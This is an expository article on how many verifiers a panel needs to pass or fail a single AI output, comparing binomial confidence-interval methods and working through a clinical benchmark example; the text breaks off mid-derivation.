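# How many verifiers it takes to classify one AI output, and why some outputs stay inconclusive

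## What it means to classify one output with a panel of verifiers

Developers and users of AI systems often have to decide whether one output is acceptable, such as an answer to a medical question, a summary of a meeting, or a block of code. A common way to decide is to show the output to several verifiers, which are people or models that each check it and return pass or fail. The verdicts often split. To interpret a split statistically, we treat the verifiers as a sample from the larger population that might have seen the output, and work out how much we can infer about that population from their votes, which is less than most people expect when the panel is small.

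### The binomial model of a panel

Take one output and hold it fixed. Draw n verifiers independently from a stated population, show each of them the output, and let k be the number who fail it. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a verifier drawn at random from that population fails this output. Under these conditions k follows a binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

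Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n verifiers fail the output. Some verifiers can be strict and others lenient, and each can be predictable, because the randomness comes from which verifiers are drawn. If 30% of a large population of verifiers would fail the output, p is 0.3, whatever their reasons.

The model's most demanding assumption is that verifiers are independent. Verifiers who talk before voting violate it. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had a panel of seven model judges assess 600 pieces of code, first voting blind and then debating. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Seven matching votes are therefore much weaker evidence after a debate than before it, and a panel should vote before it confers. Judges who don't confer are still not independent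 if they share blind spots. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate that ten judges built on large language models (LLMs) carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

### From votes to a verdict

The user also has to choose a threshold, τ, in advance, since it can't be calculated. An output counts as failing if its failure probability is above τ. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the cutoff a policy determination, and gives the example of a dataset of online comments whose creators label a comment toxic at a cutoff of 0.5. A user who wants to block any output that more than a tenth of verifiers would reject would set τ at 0.1.

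Nobody observes p directly, but a confidence interval turns the panel's count, k out of n, into a range of values of p that fit the votes reasonably well. Coverage is how often an interval method's intervals contain the true value over repeated samples. If many panels of the same size judged the same output and each produced a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain p. The 95% describes the method over many panels, not the chance that p lies inside the one interval computed from a particular panel.

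The verdict then follows from where the interval lies:

- the output fails if the whole interval is above τ;
- it passes if the whole interval is below τ;
- the result is inconclusive if the interval contains τ.

Statisticians have known rules like this for decades. *Agnostic tests can control the type I and type II errors simultaneously* (Coscrato, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) traces the idea to a short passage by Jerzy Neyman in 1976, in which a test may accept a hypothesis, reject it or remain in doubt. Allowing the third outcome makes it possible to limit both kinds of wrong verdict at once. Suppose p is below τ. A panel wrongly fails the output only if its whole interval is above τ, which means the interval misses p. A method with 95% coverage misses p in at most 5% of panels, so at most 5% of panels wrongly fail the output. The same argument limits wrong passes when p is above τ. *Interpretable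 hypothesis tests* (Coscrato, Esteves and colleagues, 2019) states this as a theorem for confidence regions in general. It also points out that a user never learns which verdicts were wrong but always knows which results were inconclusive, and can respond by collecting more data.

*Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) applies the same caution to AI evaluation. It describes a procedure for checking whether a language model's confidence signals on a benchmark mean anything. If a model scores 0.50 or more on one of the indices, the procedure labels it "Invalid" only when the lower end of the interval also exceeds 0.40, and "Indeterminate" when it doesn't.

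### Seven failures out of ten

Suppose seven of ten verifiers fail an output, and the threshold is a fail rate of 0.5. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples, and *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding, uses it to report an audit of its own data. For this panel, the 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.89. That range includes the threshold, so the result is inconclusive despite the 70% fail rate.

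Seven failures out of ten are inconclusive because a panel of ten would produce seven or more failures about 17% of the time even if exactly half the population would fail the output. If only 40% would fail it, so that the right verdict is a pass, about one panel in eighteen would still produce seven or more failures. Eight failures would also be inconclusive (0.49 to 0.94), but nine would be enough to fail the output (0.60 to 0.98). Seven failures remain inconclusive even at an 80% confidence level, because the interval then starts just below 0.50. With a larger panel, the same failure rate can be conclusive. Seventy failures out of a hundred give an interval from 0.60 to 0.78, so the output fails.

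A majority vote gives the same label whether seven of ten verifiers agree, seventy of a hundred, or all ten. According to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dataset builders commonly gather three to five ratings per item and merge them into one label before release, which erases the disagreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user when it should not), had three people and an LLM grader label each item. The grader matched the human majority on 251 of 269 items where the three people were unanimous (93%), but on only 22 of 28 where they split two to one (79%). Anyone who received only the majority labels could not have made this comparison. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because only 28 items were split and the people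 had discussed their conflicts before settling on final labels.

Some panels are designed to always reach a verdict. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write clinical notes, two models from different families try to refute each suspected error. If they disagree, one further model call decides. A suspected error upheld only by the tiebreak gets the same status as one that both models upheld. Majority rules can leave a narrow set of cases undecided. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared each physician with the consensus of nine colleagues, leaving ties unresolved but counting a five-to-four split as consensus.

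Majority voting still has the advantage of reaching a verdict more often. For an output with p = 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 and panels of ten, a majority correctly passes the output in 63% of panels, wrongly fails it in 17% and ties in 20%. The three-way rule with a 95% Wilson interval wrongly fails it in about 0.2% of panels, but correctly passes it in only 5% and returns inconclusive in the other 95%. A user who has to act today and can accept a wrong verdict from one panel in six may prefer the majority. The three-way rule shows users that the evidence is weak before they act on it.

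### What the failure probability does and does not mean

The panel estimates the share of the whole verifier population that would fail an output. This share is easy to confuse with the chance that the output is wrong or the error rate of the model that produced it, but the panel estimates neither of those.

The share of verifiers that would reject an output, p, can be far from the chance that the output is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an illustrative judge that accepts 90% of correct responses (its sensitivity is 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity is 0.7). If every verifier in a population had exactly these rates on every output, p would be 0.7 for every incorrect output and 0.1 for every correct one. An output with p = 0.7 would then be certainly wrong, even though 30% of verifiers would accept it.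 Real outputs differ in how hard their errors are to spot, so p takes many values. Estimating the chance of error from p would require knowing how often these verifiers miss errors of this kind and how common such errors are.

A false output can also have a low p. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number or a name in true statements and asked three language models whether the altered statements were factual. Without a reference to check against, all three models sometimes accepted the same false statement. A larger panel of similar models would estimate their low failure probability more precisely but would not help detect the error.

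Sometimes the standard of correctness is in doubt. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on 198 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, four models agreed in six cases on an answer that was wrong according to the answer key. In two of the six, the agreed answer was right but written in a different form. Properties such as toxicity or helpfulness may have no answer key at all. Guerdan and colleagues describe rating tasks in which informed people reasonably disagree, so an item has no single correct rating. For such items, the failure probability may be the most that anyone can know about the output, which is a good reason to estimate it well but not to call it an error rate.

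The model's error rate describes many outputs, so estimating it means counting outputs instead of verifiers. *EgoIntent* reports that 724 of 756 audited samples passed, with an interval from 94.1% to 97.0%. This uses the same formula as the ten-verifier example, but n is now the number of samples. The interval describes the dataset and doesn't show whether any particular sample is correct. Errors by the judge also distort such a rate. With the judge from Lee and colleagues, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would appear to be 60% accurate.

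*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies one automatic check. A prompt is safe if both bounds reach the threshold, risky if both fall below it, and open if the threshold lies between them. This is effectively the three-way rule, and open results were common, including 143 of 300 prompts for one small model in a test of insecure code at a threshold of 0.9. But *BEAVER*'s probability covers the responses a model might give to a fixed check, whereas a panel applies different verifiers to a single response. Every verifier can reject an output from a model with a tiny error rate, or pass one from a poor model.

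### Naming the population

The probability p that a randomly drawn verifier fails the output is defined only once the population of verifiers is specified. Guerdan and colleagues list possible populations, such as all users of a system in one region, a demographic group, or licensed radiologists. The same output can have a different failure probability in each population, and none of these is the correct one in general. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) distinguishes two populations that safety teams use. Crowd raters report on a graded scale how harmful an item seems to them, while trained raters apply detailed guidelines and label it safe or unsafe. A panel of trained raters might therefore establish that an output passes under the guidelines without establishing whether the public would object to it.

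The description should also include what the verifiers receive. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text along with each claim, unanimous acceptance of false claims fell to zero. The reference text changed the failure probabilities, although the models and claims stayed the same. The wording of the question can also change them, because a rater who finds both yes and no reasonable must still choose one if the form allows only one answer. A usable statement of p is therefore something like "the chance that a licensed radiologist fails the draft report when shown it with the scan and asked whether it misses a finding". Ten colleagues from the same office are at best a sample of that office, not of licensed radiologists in general.

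### What fixes the size of the panel

Once the population is named, four choices determine how many verifiers a panel needs: the interval method, the confidence level, the threshold and the tolerance. Different methods give different intervals for the same votes, and a higher confidence level widens the interval. The threshold, τ, is the value the interval must exclude for the panel to reach a verdict. The margin, δ, is the distance between p and τ, and the tolerance is the smallest margin at which the user still requires a verdict. Outputs with smaller margins may stay inconclusive.

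The user should make these choices, and fix n, before seeing any votes. As Manathunga (2026) explains in *StatClaim*, a programming language for study designs, a guarantee for one analysis at a fixed sample size does not automatically hold for someone who keeps checking the data and stops at a convenient moment.

Of the four, people most often forget the tolerance, but without it the question has no answer. Even a well-chosen panel reaches a verdict only with some probability, because votes vary from one draw to the next. With ten verifiers, a threshold of 0.5 and a 95% Wilson interval, an output that 70% of the population would fail gets a verdict about 15% of the time, and that verdict is almost always right. If only 52% would fail it, the panel reaches a verdict about 2% of the time, and a third of those verdicts are wrong.

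## A unanimous panel: the smallest number of verifiers that can decide

A unanimous fail vote is the strongest evidence a panel of a given size can produce against an output. If the interval from that vote still contains the threshold, any split vote from the same panel would be inconclusive too. The smallest panel that can classify an output as failing is therefore the smallest one whose unanimous fail vote gives an interval wholly above the threshold. The same reasoning applies to passing, where the strongest evidence is a vote with no fails. In both cases, n is the number of verifiers who judge one output.

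The size of the smallest unanimous panel that can decide depends on how the user computes the interval. At a threshold of 0.5 and 95% confidence, five standard methods give minimums from one to six verifiers.

### Five intervals for the same votes

The observed failure rate, k/n, is written p̂. α is the share of panels in which the user is willing to let the interval miss p, so it is 0.05 at 95% confidence. Three of the methods also use z, the number of standard errors on either side of the mean that enclose the chosen share of a normal distribution. z is 1.96 at 95% confidence and 2.58 at 99%.

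The Wald interval is the one most introductory textbooks teach. It estimates the standard error from the observed rate and goes z standard errors in each direction:

p̂ ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The second method goes back to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. It takes each candidate value of p in turn and asks what the standard error would be if that value were true. The candidate stays in the interval if the observed rate is within z of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two limits:

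(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± ( z√n / (n + z²) ) · √( p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n) )

The Agresti–Coull interval is a simplification of Wilson's. It keeps the same centre, p̃ = (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), and puts it into the Wald formula with n + z² in place of n:

p̃ ± z · √( p̃(1 − p̃) / (n + z²) )

At 95% confidence, z² is close to 4, so this amounts to adding two imaginary failures and two passes to the votes before using the textbook formula.

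Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, worked with the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. Their lower limit, L, is the value of p at which k or more failures would have probability α/2. Their upper limit, U, is the value at which k or fewer failures would have that probability:

P(k or more failures | p = L) = α/2 and P(k or fewer failures | p = U) = α/2

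Statisticians often call this the exact interval, because it involves no approximation to the binomial.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for p, which carries about as much weight as one extra vote split evenly between pass and fail. After the votes, the distribution becomes Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2), and the interval is what remains after cutting α/2 of the probability from each end. When the vote is unanimous, the usual convention extends the interval to 0 if k = 0 or to 1 if k = n.

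Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of each of these intervals. The Wald interval did badly even in cases that textbooks treat as safe. With p at 0.5, the 95% interval covered p 85.4% of the time for samples of 12, 95.1% for samples of 17 and 90.4% for samples of 18. Coverage jumps because k is a whole number, so a small change in n or p can remove one possible count, and all its probability, from the set of counts whose intervals contain p. At 99% confidence and a sample size of 20, the Wald interval fell short of its stated coverage at every value of p, and its coverage averaged 88.3%.

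Coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals was close to 95% on average, though both can fall below it, most sharply when p is very near 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95% but is often well above it. The Agresti–Coull interval also tends to cover too much near 0 and 1. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found it the longest on average of the four alternatives to Wald that they compared. In their 2001 paper, they recommend either Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is better than “exact” for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, had found Wilson's coverage close to the stated level even for very small samples.

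### Why Wald fails after one vote

If a single verifier fails an output, p̂ is 1 and p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the Wald interval runs from 1 to 1. It excludes every threshold below 1, so one vote is enough to classify the output as failing. If the verifier passes the output instead, the interval runs from 0 to 0, and the output passes at every threshold above 0. With one verifier, the Wald interval never contains p unless p is exactly 0 or 1. Adding verifiers doesn't fix this, because the interval has zero width whenever they all agree.

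The same defect affects larger samples. In *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation (Extended Abstract)*, Marchesin and Silvello estimated the accuracy of databases of facts by checking randomly chosen facts, so n here is the number of facts rather than verifiers. They checked at least 30 facts and stopped once the interval extended no more than five percentage points either side of the estimate. On a sample of the YAGO database, where 99% of facts are correct, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy in only 20% of 1,000 runs that used simple random sampling, while the Wilson interval contained it in 99%.

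Most of that gap comes from unanimous samples. If 99% of facts are correct, the chance that the first 30 are all correct is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. In each of those runs, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 100%, so the procedure stops with an interval that misses the true value. Wilson's interval would still be too wide at that point, so checking would continue until at least the 35th fact. The improvement required only 7 more facts per run on average, 40 instead of 33.

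### The minimum for a unanimous failure

For a unanimous panel the Wilson formula becomes very simple. Setting k = n makes p̂(1 − p̂) zero, and what remains of the second term is (z²/2)/(n + z²). Subtracting this from the centre gives

Wilson lower bound = n / (n + z²)

A unanimous panel of n verifiers can decide when n is greater than τz²/(1 − τ), where τ is the threshold and z is the critical value for the chosen confidence level. At a threshold of 0.5, this simplifies to z², which is 3.84 at 95% confidence and 6.63 at 99%, so the minimum panels are four and seven verifiers. If exactly half the population would fail the output, a unanimous panel of n is √n standard errors from the expected result. Four verifiers give 2.0 standard errors, just over the 1.96 required at 95% confidence, while three give only 1.73.

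For Clopper–Pearson, the chance that all n verifiers fail the output is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α/2 and solving for p gives

Clopper–Pearson lower bound = (α/2)^(1/n)

The bound exceeds τ exactly when τⁿ is less than α/2. At 95% confidence, this means an output right at the threshold must have less than a 2.5% chance of failing unanimously. If the threshold is 0.5, five verifiers would all fail such an output one time in 32 (3.1%), which is too often, but six would do so only one time in 64 (1.6%). The minimum is therefore six verifiers, or eight at 99% confidence.

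When no verifier fails the output, each upper bound is one minus the corresponding lower bound for unanimous failure: z²/(n + z²) for Wilson and 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) for Clopper–Pearson. The table gives the smallest unanimous panel that resolves an output under each method. At a threshold of 0.5, the number is the same whether all the verifiers fail the output or all pass it. At the lower thresholds, it is the number of verifiers who must all pass the output for it to be classified as passing. The last row uses a one-sided bound, which allows the full α for error in one direction.

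| Interval method | τ = 0.5, 95% | τ = 0.5, 99% | τ = 0.10, 95% | τ = 0.05, 95% | τ = 0.01, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jeffreys | 4 | 6 | 24 | 49 | 250 |
| Wilson | 4 | 7 | 35 | 73 | 381 |
| Agresti–Coull | 5 | 9 | 42 | 89 | 460 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 6 | 8 | 36 | 72 | 368 |
| Clopper–Pearson, one-sided | 5 | 7 | 29 | 59 | 299 |

The Jeffreys row lists smaller panels than the Clopper–Pearson row, but the Jeffreys interval is least reliable when the vote is unanimous. An output with a failure probability just above 0.10 should not pass at that threshold, yet all 24 verifiers would pass it about 8% of the time. Brown and colleagues point out that the interval's upper limit is too small after zero failures and its lower limit too large after n failures. Their correction replaces the Jeffreys limits for unanimous results with the Clopper–Pearson ones, so the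 modified method has the same minimum panel sizes as Clopper–Pearson.

### Low thresholds make passing expensive

A lower threshold requires more verifiers because a pass then has to rule out smaller failure probabilities. With a threshold τ of 0.10, an output that 15% of verifiers would reject should fail, yet ten verifiers would all pass it about one time in five. Making such a rejection rate implausible takes many more unanimous votes, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.01 raises the Wilson minimum from 35 verifiers to 381.

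For a unanimous panel, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson need nearly the same number of verifiers, although Clopper–Pearson needs 50% more at a threshold of 0.5. After n votes with no failures, the upper bound is approximately 3.84/n for Wilson and 3.69/n for Clopper–Pearson, so Clopper–Pearson needs slightly fewer verifiers at the smallest thresholds. At 0.10 it needs one more than Wilson, because the chance of no failures among 35 verifiers when the failure rate equals the threshold is 2.503%, just above the 2.5% that Clopper–Pearson allows.

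Failing an output at a low threshold takes far fewer votes. At a threshold of 0.10, two fail votes from two verifiers are enough under Clopper–Pearson, because this would happen only 1% of the time if p were 0.10. Under Wilson, a single fail vote from one verifier is enough, because the interval's lower bound is then 1/(1 + 3.84), or 0.21. That is too few, since almost 10% of single votes would fail an output just under the threshold. A team that uses Wilson with a low threshold should therefore set a minimum panel size, or use Clopper–Pearson for fail verdicts.

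### One-sided bounds and the rule of three

A team deciding whether to release an output may only need to know whether p is below the threshold. If it isn't, or if the evidence is too weak to tell, the output goes back for more work either way. The team then needs only an upper bound on p, and can use the whole 5% allowance for the chance of that bound being too low. With zero failures, the exact one-sided upper bound at 95% is the value of p that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Requiring this bound to be below the threshold gives

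n > ln(0.05) / ln(1 − τ)

This comes to 29 verifiers for a threshold of 0.10, 59 for 0.05 and 299 for 0.01.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So the upper bound after n clean votes is approximately 3/n, and the required panel is approximately 3/τ, which gives 30, 60 or 300 verifiers for τ = 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. The rule is safe because it slightly overstates the bound, and it works well from about 30 votes upwards. It is poor for very small panels, since three clean votes give an uninformative bound of 1 when the exact bound is 0.63. The constant becomes 3.7 for a two-sided 95% interval and 4.6 for a one-sided 99% bound.

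The rule also works for repeated trials of one system, where n is the number of trials instead of verifiers. A robot that succeeds in all of 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, by the exact one-sided bound. Readers cannot calculate this bound without the number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands gave the number of trials behind a reported success rate.

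Textbooks usually allow a one-sided bound only if the user chose the direction before seeing the data. A panel that may either pass or fail an output can use one-sided 95% bounds in both directions, failing the output if the lower bound is above τ and passing it if the upper bound is below τ. Together the two bounds form a 90% interval, so reporting them as a 95% interval would be wrong. The chance of a wrong verdict on any given output is still at most 5%, because the output is on only one side of the threshold, so only one kind of wrong verdict is possible, and the exact bound limits the probability of that kind.

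A user who reports only verdicts can therefore justify using the one-sided numbers in both directions, including five verifiers at a threshold of 0.5. A user who also reports the interval as a 95% interval needs the two-sided numbers. Nobody should switch from a two-sided interval to a one-sided bound after finding the result inconclusive and still claim 95% for the interval.

The argument fails for the Wilson interval because its ends are not individually accurate. Brown and colleagues explain that the errors at the two ends largely cancel, which gives the whole interval good coverage. A verdict depends on one end at a time, so it doesn't benefit from the cancellation. With a threshold of 0.10, a one-sided Wilson bound would pass an output after 25 clean votes, but an output just above the threshold would get 25 clean votes about 7% of the time.

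### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

At a threshold of 0.5, a unanimous panel needs six verifiers if 95% is the minimum coverage for every value of p, as with Clopper–Pearson, or four if it is the average coverage over all values of p, as with Wilson.

For a panel of four, the nominal 95% Wilson interval has an average coverage of 95.6% if all values of p from 0 to 1 are weighted equally. But if p is 0.5, its coverage is only 87.5%, because two of the 16 equally likely sequences of votes are unanimous and both give intervals that exclude 0.5. If p is just under 0.046, coverage falls to 83%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same panel has an average coverage of 99.2%. Its coverage never falls below 95%, but it is much wider than a user who asked for 95% may have wanted.

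These gaps affect verdicts because the guarantee that at most 5% of panels will wrongly fail an output depends on coverage never dropping below 95%. With four verifiers and the Wilson interval, an output with p just under 0.5 would wrongly fail in almost 6.25% of panels. With six verifiers, the figure is below 1.6%.

Statisticians disagreed about this in the comments published with Brown and colleagues' 2001 paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that it is better for a method to exceed its claimed coverage than to fall short of it, and that the resulting intervals can be only slightly wider. They compared the paper's recommended intervals with two refined exact methods, which guarantee at least the claimed coverage, as Clopper–Pearson does, but exceed it by less. For samples of 25, the Jeffreys interval was at most 0.025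 shorter than the intervals from these two methods.

The authors replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a guarantee calculated from one is also approximate in practice. They preferred an interval with coverage close to 95% to a longer one whose coverage stays above 95%. They also argued that exact intervals add more length than Corcoran and Mehta suggested, and could be 8% to 10% longer on average. In defense of exact methods, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that they are reasonable because the binomial model often describes the data accurately, not just approximately, and that some regulators require them.

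The binomial model assumes that verifiers vote independently, but they often don't, and an exact interval doesn't correct for this. That weakens the case for insisting on a guarantee, but it isn't a reason to prefer the Wilson interval. Votes that tend to agree make unanimous panels more common than the binomial formula predicts, so the Wilson interval, which already gives too much weight to unanimity, would overstate the evidence even more.

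Clopper–Pearson is also less wasteful than it looks for unanimous votes at a threshold of 0.5. Thomas Santner, another of the commenters, described symmetry as a minimal requirement for a binomial interval: swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" should give the mirror-image interval. A symmetric method that excludes 0.5 after n failures out of n must therefore also exclude it after n passes. If p is 0.5, the vote is unanimous with probability 2/2ⁿ, which is 6.25% for five verifiers and 3.1% for six. A method that guarantees 95% coverage can exclude the true value at most 5% of the time, so no symmetric two-sided method with that guarantee can reach a verdict with fewer than six verifiers.

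For a decision about one output, the guarantee is usually worth having. It requires two extra verifiers at a threshold of 0.5, one at 0.10, and none at 0.05 or 0.01. Average coverage makes more sense for someone who classifies thousands of outputs with widely varying failure probabilities and cares about the overall number of mistakes. Even then, the relevant average is over the outputs in that batch, so a good average over all values of p offers little reassurance if many of those outputs have failure probabilities where Wilson's coverage is low.

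### What three or five verifiers can decide

Pandita and colleagues noted that datasets are commonly built with three to five ratings per item. At a threshold of 0.5, a panel of three can never resolve an output under a 95% Wilson interval, because even its strongest result, three failures out of three, has a lower bound of 0.44 (0.29 under Clopper–Pearson). Three matching verdicts are weak evidence, because if the population were evenly divided about an output, three verifiers would still all agree one time in four.

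Five verifiers can resolve an output under Wilson only if they are unanimous, which gives a lower bound of 0.57. Under two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson, they can never resolve it, because the lower bound after five failures is 0.48. A team that has already settled on five verifiers can still get a verdict by choosing a two-sided 90% interval in advance (equivalently, one-sided 95% bounds) or by adding a sixth verifier. Three verifiers would need a confidence level below 75% under Clopper–Pearson, which few users would want to report.

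There is a Bayesian case for treating three matching votes as more informative than this. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the history of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability that an event will occur again after m occurrences in a row as (m + 1)/(m + 2). After three failures from three verifiers, the next verifier would fail the output with probability 4/5. The rule assumes that all values of p were equally likely beforehand, and under that assumption the chance that p is above 0.5 is about 94%. But if the system usually produces good outputs, high values of p were unlikely before the vote, and it is more likely that the three failures came from an unlucky draw of strict verifiers. A user who knows how often the system goes wrong can put that knowledge into the prior, but without it the 94% is hard to defend.

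At a low threshold such as 0.10, a panel of three or five can fail an output but can never pass one, which is a more serious problem. Five clean votes still leave a Wilson upper bound of 0.43 and a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.52, so the output might be one that two verifiers in five would reject. A team that treats "nobody objected" as a pass is applying a much looser standard than the one it wrote down.

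Three ratings per item are too few to reach a verdict on each item, but they may still be enough to estimate the average failure rate across a large dataset, because thousands of items contribute to that estimate.

The minimum panel sizes in the table make a verdict possible but don't guarantee one. At those sizes, except in the Wald row, a single dissent leaves the result inconclusive. If 90% of the population would fail an output, six verifiers will all fail it only 53% of the time. If 70% would fail it, all six will do so only 12% of the time. A pass at a low threshold is also hard to get. If only 2% of verifiers would reject an output, a panel of 36 will pass it unanimously less than half the time.

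## AusClinBench: a score close to its threshold, and the number needed to decide it

When a panel splits, as most do, the number of verifiers needed for a verdict depends on how far the observed share is from the threshold. A recent medical benchmark shows how large that number becomes when the share is close to the threshold. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) asked 28 AI models 142 questions about the rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which services a doctor may bill. A program compared each answer with a key and marked it right or wrong. Here n is the number of questions put to one model, rather than the number of verifiers, and the share is the model's accuracy on questions of this kind. The arithmetic is the same as for a panel, except that a high share is now good.

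### An undecided score

Before running any model, Epstein decided to judge the leading one by the three-way rule, using a 95% Wilson interval. Models fail if the leader's whole interval is below the threshold, and an inconclusive result means more items are needed. The leader, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored items correctly without seeing the text of the rules. (The other five items have no settled answer, and Epstein scored them separately.) Its accuracy was 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. That interval includes the 95% threshold, so the result was inconclusive. Epstein estimates that if the model kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 items to put the whole interval below 95%.

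With 137 items, the leader fails with 125 or fewer correct answers and passes with 136 or 137. Any score from 126 to 135 is inconclusive.

*Rigel-Ladon* (2026), an evaluation of a model that chooses between options, uses an asymmetric rule for many of its tests. A system passes only if its whole interval is on the safe side of the threshold, but it fails if its observed score is on the wrong side. GPT-6 Astra Pro would fail under that rule because its score of 92.7% is below 95%. But a model with a true accuracy of 96% would also fail about 31% of 137-item tests. The asymmetry makes sense if wrongly passing a system is much worse than wrongly failing it, but the rule no longer limits wrong fails to 5%.

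### The threshold and the answer keys

Epstein originally set the threshold at 90% and raised it to 95% on 7 September 2026, after seeing results. He argued that a model that gets one rule in ten wrong is not fit to decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. The change made it easier for a model to fail. At 90%, the leader would have failed with 116 or fewer correct answers and passed with 131 or more. At 95%, those cutoffs are 125 and 136. He also discloses that a fail was the result that would have continued his project.

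The change didn't affect the verdict, because the interval contains both 90% and 95%, but this was partly luck. With 120 correct answers, for example, the leader would have been undecided at the old threshold and failed at the new one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a study of language models that read very long texts, avoids this problem by publishing its pass and fail thresholds before applying the tests to the released models. *Rigel-Ladon* also fixed its thresholds in the test plan, and reports how far each could move before the verdict changed. For Epstein's leader, any threshold from 87.1% to 96.0% gives the same undecided result.

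The verdict is more sensitive to the answer keys. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all of them, and nobody has yet reviewed them independently. If one of the leading model's 127 correct answers was marked correct because of an error in the key, its interval would become 86.2% to 95.5%, and the verdict would still be undecided. If two were, the interval would be 85.3% to 94.9%, and the verdict would be that models fail. Nine of the model's ten misses would have to be errors in the key for its whole interval to be above the threshold.

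An earlier release contained one such error. It took the minimum length of preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever from a 2017 review, but the national guideline had changed the rule in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong. Correcting the key raised the leader's score from 126 to 127, and Epstein's estimate of the number of items needed rose from about 205 to about 350.

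The Wilson interval doesn't allow for wrong answer keys, or for a model giving different answers on different days. When Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, the results matched on 276 of 284 answers. At that rate, about four of 137 would differ between runs, although some of the changes would cancel out. The leader's score was also the highest of 28, so luck is more likely to have raised it than lowered it.

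### Where the 350 items come from

Because the Wilson interval uses each candidate value's own standard error, we can test the threshold directly, without calculating the ends of the interval. With p̂ as the observed share, the interval excludes τ exactly when

|p̂ − τ| > z · √( τ(1 − τ) / n )

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n > z² · τ(1 − τ) / (p̂ − τ)²

For the benchmark, z² is 3.84, τ is 0.95 and the gap between score and threshold is 0.023. The formula gives about 345 items, close to Epstein's estimate. Under the original threshold of 90%, the same score would have needed about 474 items to be classified as above the threshold. The number is higher even though the gap is slightly wider, at 0.027, because τ(1 − τ) is almost twice as large at 90% as at 95%.

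For a unanimous panel, p̂ is 1 and the formula reduces to τz²/(1 − τ), the minimum from the previous section. For a split panel, halving the gap between the observed share and the threshold quadruples the number needed, because the gap is squared in the denominator. Correcting a single key narrowed the leader's gap from 3.0 points to 2.3, and so raised the number of items needed by about 70%.

*Screen Before You Interpret* gives another set of figures that follow this formula, with a model's errors as the units. One of its checks tests whether a model stands by more than 90% of its wrong answers. A model that stands by all of them needs at least 35 errors for the Wilson lower bound to exceed 90%. The minimum rises to 71 errors at an observed rate of 97%, to 97 errors at 96%, and to 139 errors at 95%. Half of the 20 models in the study made fewer than 35 errors, so the most accurate models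 were the hardest to judge on this check.

### Why that number gives only an even chance

These figures treat the observed share as fixed, but it will vary from sample to sample. Suppose GPT-6 Astra Pro's true accuracy is 92.7% and it takes a new test of 345 items. The interval will exclude 95% only if the new score is 92.7% or lower. The score is about as likely to fall above the true value as below it, so the test has only about an even chance of being conclusive.

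*Holding onto power* (Metcalfe, 2011) makes the same point about clinical trials. If planners choose a trial's sample size based only on the width of the confidence interval, the trial has a 50:50 chance of detecting a real effect of the size they care about. Metcalfe describes statistical power as an increase in the sample size to cover the half of trials in which the observed effect happens to be smaller than the real one.

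To work out how much inflation a panel needs, suppose that an output's failure probability, p, is above the threshold. The panel fails the output if the observed share is above a cutoff:

cutoff = τ + z · √( τ(1 − τ) / n )

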